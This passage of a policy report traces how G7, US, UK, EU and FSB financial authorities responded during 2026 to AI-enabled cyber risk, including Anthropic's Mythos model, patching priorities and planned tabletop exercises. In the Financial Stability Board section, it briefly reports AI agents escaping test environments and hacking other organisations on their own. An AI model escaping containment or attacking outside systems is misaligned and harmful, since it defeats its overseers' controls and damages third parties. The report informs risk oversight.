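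That much detail can help firms, but it also burdens them. The four stages reduce the burden for firms that use little AI, but they are based on how a firm uses AI, not on its size. A small bank that lets AI make decisions with sensitive data could therefore face the same 230 objectives as a global bank, with far fewer people to work through them.

When Treasury released the framework, Derek Theurer, who was performing the duties of deputy secretary, said in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* that the AI Action Plan required "more than aspirational statements". He was not talking about the G7, and Treasury's tools are voluntary too. A bank that ignores the framework does not break any rule by doing so, although American Banker described it as "mandating" shutdown mechanisms. KPMG warns that following the sample controls does not guarantee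 that a firm will satisfy its regulators or auditors.

Lowenstein Sandler nevertheless expects examiners to start using the framework. Another law firm, ZwillGen, predicts in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) that it will become a reference in examinations and contract negotiations. Law firms earn money from clients who worry about regulatory scrutiny, and KPMG, which helped write the framework, sells services for adopting it. The prediction is still plausible, because examiners already work from numbered lists of controls. An examiner can much more easily ask a bank for its records under Measure 2.10.1 than for proof that its governance is "responsive to emerging AI risks".

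## What have financial authorities done about AI cyber risk since the statement?

In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group expected AI to help attackers search networks and software for weak points, which "could lead to increased effectiveness of attacks". Seven months later the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the model could both find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. In one test, the company's security team compromised a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

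Anthropic restricted the model to a small number of technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could secure important software before similar models became widely available.

AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, some experts thought Mythos might have an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses, while others wanted more testing before judging it. The G7 group had written only in general terms that AI could help criminals exploit flaws more easily, quickly and widely.

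### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

According to Sweden's financial supervisor, several AI models showed in 2026 that they could largely automate cyberattacks, for example by finding weak points in a company's systems (reported in Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*).

This is close to what the G7 group predicted when it wrote that AI could give attackers more "precision, speed, and scale", but the group underestimated how large and how fast the change would be.

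Colliander describes a wave of attacks on large South Korean banks, including Shinhan Bank and KB Kookmin Bank, that exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people. The hackers reportedly used advanced AI tools. Colliander also cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) finding that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers had barely closed a flaw before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. Banks therefore have less time to install patches, though the figure does not show how much of the increase came from AI.

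### Treasury and the banks

On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest American banks to Treasury's headquarters at short notice. Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank already had access to the Anthropic model. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

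If they also gave the banks specific instructions, those were not made public. The G7 group had suggested that authorities encourage senior leaders to engage with AI and cybersecurity, and this was a forceful way of doing so. The group was not reported to be involved.

Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". But *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (2026), published on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, attributes the decision to Anthropic's own tests. Both accounts could be true. Either way, banks gained time because a developer delayed a release, a measure the G7 group had not discussed in 2025.

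Other finance ministries and central banks soon took up the matter. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. A week later, ministers and central bankers discussed Mythos at the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Washington. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported that the model dominated the discussions and quoted Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, calling it "a very serious challenge for all of us". The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026) described the war in the Middle East as the main concern and Mythos as an added source of dread, with more questions than answers.

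Treasury continued the series with two roundtables. The U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) describes the one on 27 April, where banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators discussed cybersecurity and risk management. The last was on 19 May, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026). Bessent stressed there the economic advantage for countries that use AI well. These meetings fit the G7 group's advice to talk with industry, but Treasury had planned the series as a forum on AI adoption and ran it through offices other than OCCIP, which sits on the group.

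*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that one of Bessent's concerns came from financial institutions, which had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems banks use to send each other money. The G7 group's 2025 statement had discussed dependence on shared AI providers, but a successful attack on a central bank's payment system could affect even a bank that uses no AI.

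Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May and announced a working group of 36 organisations that would receive input from the U.S. government, Okasaka reported for Reuters. Its members include the Bank of Japan, large and online banks, and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI. This standing forum is the national measure that most closely matches the G7 group's suggestion that authorities track AI capabilities together with the companies that build the models.

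### The British statement of 15 May

The Bank of England, HM Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, issued a joint statement on frontier AI on 15 May. They were much blunter than the G7 group, saying that current models exceed what "a skilled practitioner could achieve", while working faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. They told boards to understand the risk well enough to set strategy, and firms to consider automated defences and whether they had suitable insurance.

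The difference from the G7 statement is easiest to see in how each text deals with software flaws.

| Point | G7 group, September 2025 | British authorities, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | AI can help attackers search faster and can help defenders detect flaws | AI can quickly find, and help exploit, a potentially large number of flaws |
| Repairing them | AI can help decide which to repair first | Firms should rank and repair flaws faster, more often and at scale |
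| Suppliers' software | Compromised software can introduce backdoors | Firms should track outside software and be ready to repair many flaws that others find in it |
| Unsupported systems | No mention | Investment should reflect the added exposure |
| Risks of repairing quickly | No mention | Firms should limit them |

The G7 group mentioned software patching only as a task that AI could help with, and none of its seven questions covered whether a bank could patch quickly enough. The British authorities' main point was speed. They also recognised that this is difficult, because a rushed patch can break a payment system. A bank that used to install patches once a month may need more test systems, more night staff and a reliable way to undo a faulty patch.

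The British text is not a new rule, and a footnote describes it as reinforcing "existing messages" without introducing new expectations. But the authorities tied their advice to operational resilience rules that already bind firms. The G7 group could not do this because it has no rules of its own. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) describes the text as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply those rules. A British bank would therefore find it harder to justify ignoring the May text than the G7 paper.

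The Bank of England co-chairs the G7 group, and HM Treasury had republished the 2025 statement, so the UK authorities certainly knew of it. They nevertheless referred firms to their own earlier work on cyber resilience, to the National Cyber Security Centre and to a British industry group, and did not present their text as a G7 product.

### The group's exercise and new assignment

Three days later, on 18 May, the group finished a cross-border exercise in which finance ministries, central banks, and bank and market supervisors had to coordinate their response to a large cyberattack on all the G7 jurisdictions. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) does not mention AI in the scenario, and nothing else indicates that this was an AI exercise.

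The 2026 scenario resembled that of April 2024, when 23 authorities rehearsed their response to an attack on financial firms and market infrastructure. Private companies also took part in 2024, according to the Banque de France. For 2026, the group listed only public authorities and did not say how many participants there were. It said that the 2026 exercise tested improvements identified in earlier ones, and that it had adopted a long-term strategy for holding exercises more often and more consistently. This commitment is firmer than any in the AI statement, in which the group promised only further dialogue.

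This kind of coordination would also help in an AI-driven attack, since ministries need to know whom to call no matter what tools the attackers use. But an exercise without AI may not test the conditions that worried officials in April, such as many flaws being discovered at once in software that most banks share.

On 19 May, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors (2026) wrote that the Cyber Expert Group was making "additional efforts to map cybersecurity risks and opportunities" related to AI. Where appropriate, the group would also improve information sharing and identify best practices in light of recent frontier models. Katayama named Mythos as the reason in Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026).

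G7 leaders repeated the assignment at their summit in Evian, France, on 17 June. In almost the same words as their ministers, they asked the "G7 cyber expert group" to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices". They set no deadline and did not ask for a publication. Best practices would still go further than the 2025 statement, because a bank could learn from them what has worked elsewhere instead of being asked whether its plans are up to date.

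The leaders also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups. The separate Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of those agencies, had already chosen the risks of advanced AI as one of its four priorities for 2026, according to the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune.

Deciding who could use the best models for defence was a harder question at Evian. The week before, President Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders then discussed a scheme to give access to "trusted partners", either countries or companies. In 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group had encouraged financial firms to explore AI for cyber defence without considering that a government might block some firms' access to it.

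### Which flaws to repair first

By July, Katayama had turned to the problem that a bank cannot repair all the flaws in its systems at once if an AI model finds a very large number of them. She said that institutions "need to decide the order of priority" and that the G7 would discuss criteria for doing so, according to Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). She was also negotiating with the United States over major Japanese institutions' access to the models.

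Suppose a scan finds 600 flaws at a bank that can test and install 40 repairs a week. Fixing them all would take 15 weeks. If only 60 affect systems that move money or that outsiders can reach, the bank can fix those in a week and a half. Shared criteria would be especially useful for software that many banks buy from the same supplier, because the supplier would otherwise receive a different list of urgent requests from each bank.

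The 2025 statement contains no such criteria, and the British authorities left the ranking to each firm. Katayama did not say whether the Cyber Expert Group would draft criteria, and the G7 does not appear to have published any.

### The Financial Stability Board's letter

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, and in that role he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. In the letter, dated 28 August and published on 31 August, he called cyber risk the most immediate concern raised by frontier AI. The Financial Stability Board (2026) summarises three requests: governments should support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models, financial firms should be able to respond to and recover from attacks, and critical technology suppliers should be resilient.

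The first request goes well beyond the G7 statement, which was about how financial firms and authorities should deal with existing AI. Bailey wanted governments to pay attention earlier, when developers decide who gets a model. He wrote that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to Seers, who covered the letter for Reuters. Financial supervisors can do little about this themselves because they oversee banks, not AI developers.

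*Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Bailey asking for the ability to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal". This means starting with empty machines and reinstalling everything, in case the attackers have altered software that still seems to work. A bank can only do this if it keeps clean copies of its programs and records where an intruder cannot reach them. The G7 group asked in 2025 whether incident plans were up to date, but not whether a bank could rebuild its systems from nothing. Colliander reports that in October the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said banks could no longer assume their defences would hold against AI-driven attacks, and that the Bank was working with them on such recovery plans.

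Muncaster also mentions several incidents that AI companies reported in 2026, in which agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations with no criminals involved. The G7 group did not list this kind of harm among its risks. Bailey's request about safe release comes closest to covering it, but these agents did their damage during testing, when controls on release might not yet apply.

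The letter is not binding, and the Board said only that it was considering what steps it could take within its mandate. The G20 ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, as the letter came out. They backed investment in AI and called for responsible innovation and financial stability, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). The Cyber Expert Group had no stated role in the letter, though the Bank of England links the Group to the Board.

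European authorities had stronger tools. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning about AI-driven attacks in July. On 29 September Sweden's financial supervisor announced that it would visit firms to examine their defences against such attacks. Sweden is not in the G7, but it applies DORA, the EU's binding law on technology risk. In May, after surveying 50 firms, the supervisor had already found that many did not meet DORA's requirements, with gaps in areas such as crisis and recovery plans, according to Colliander. Swedish firms may therefore have to correct weaknesses that the G7 group could only ask about.

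### The Bangkok decision

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met again in Bangkok on 15 October, during the IMF's annual meeting. Katayama told reporters the next day that they had approved tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks, which their deputies had already discussed. An official at Japan's finance ministry said the exercises would test how financial authorities respond, and the results would help them revise their crisis manuals. Private institutions might take part, depending on the scenario.

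The official communiqué was vaguer. In the passage quoted by Radiocor's *G7*, the French presidency wrote that ministers and governors had discussed how frontier AI affects cyber risk and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". Radiocor took this as only partly confirming earlier press reports about the exercises. The evidence for the decision therefore comes mainly from Katayama and the Japanese official.

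It is nonetheless the clearest step the G7 has taken beyond the 2025 statement. The Cyber Expert Group had asked financial institutions whether their incident plans covered AI-enhanced attacks. The ministers now intend to test their own readiness for such attacks. A useful scenario might have attackers exploit the same flaw at dozens of banks within hours, forcing officials to decide which institutions to help first and what to tell the public before they know the cause.

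Nobody has said publicly that the Cyber Expert Group will run the exercises. It would be the obvious choice, because it organised those of 2024 and 2026 and has adopted a strategy for more. As of 17 October, officials had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) adds that the length and scenarios were also unknown. No date or result seems to have emerged by early December. The group also appears not to have published an AI paper since its 2025 statement, which was the only one on AI among its recent publications when it announced the May exercise.

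The work will probably continue under an American G7 presidency, since the United States takes over from France in 2027. Francis Brooke, then performing the duties of deputy Treasury secretary, said Treasury "looks forward to deepening practical cooperation" through the group, but he did not mention AI (U.S. Treasury, 2026). Treasury will co-chair the group while its own government sets the G7's agenda, which should make the exercises easier to schedule if Bessent wants them.
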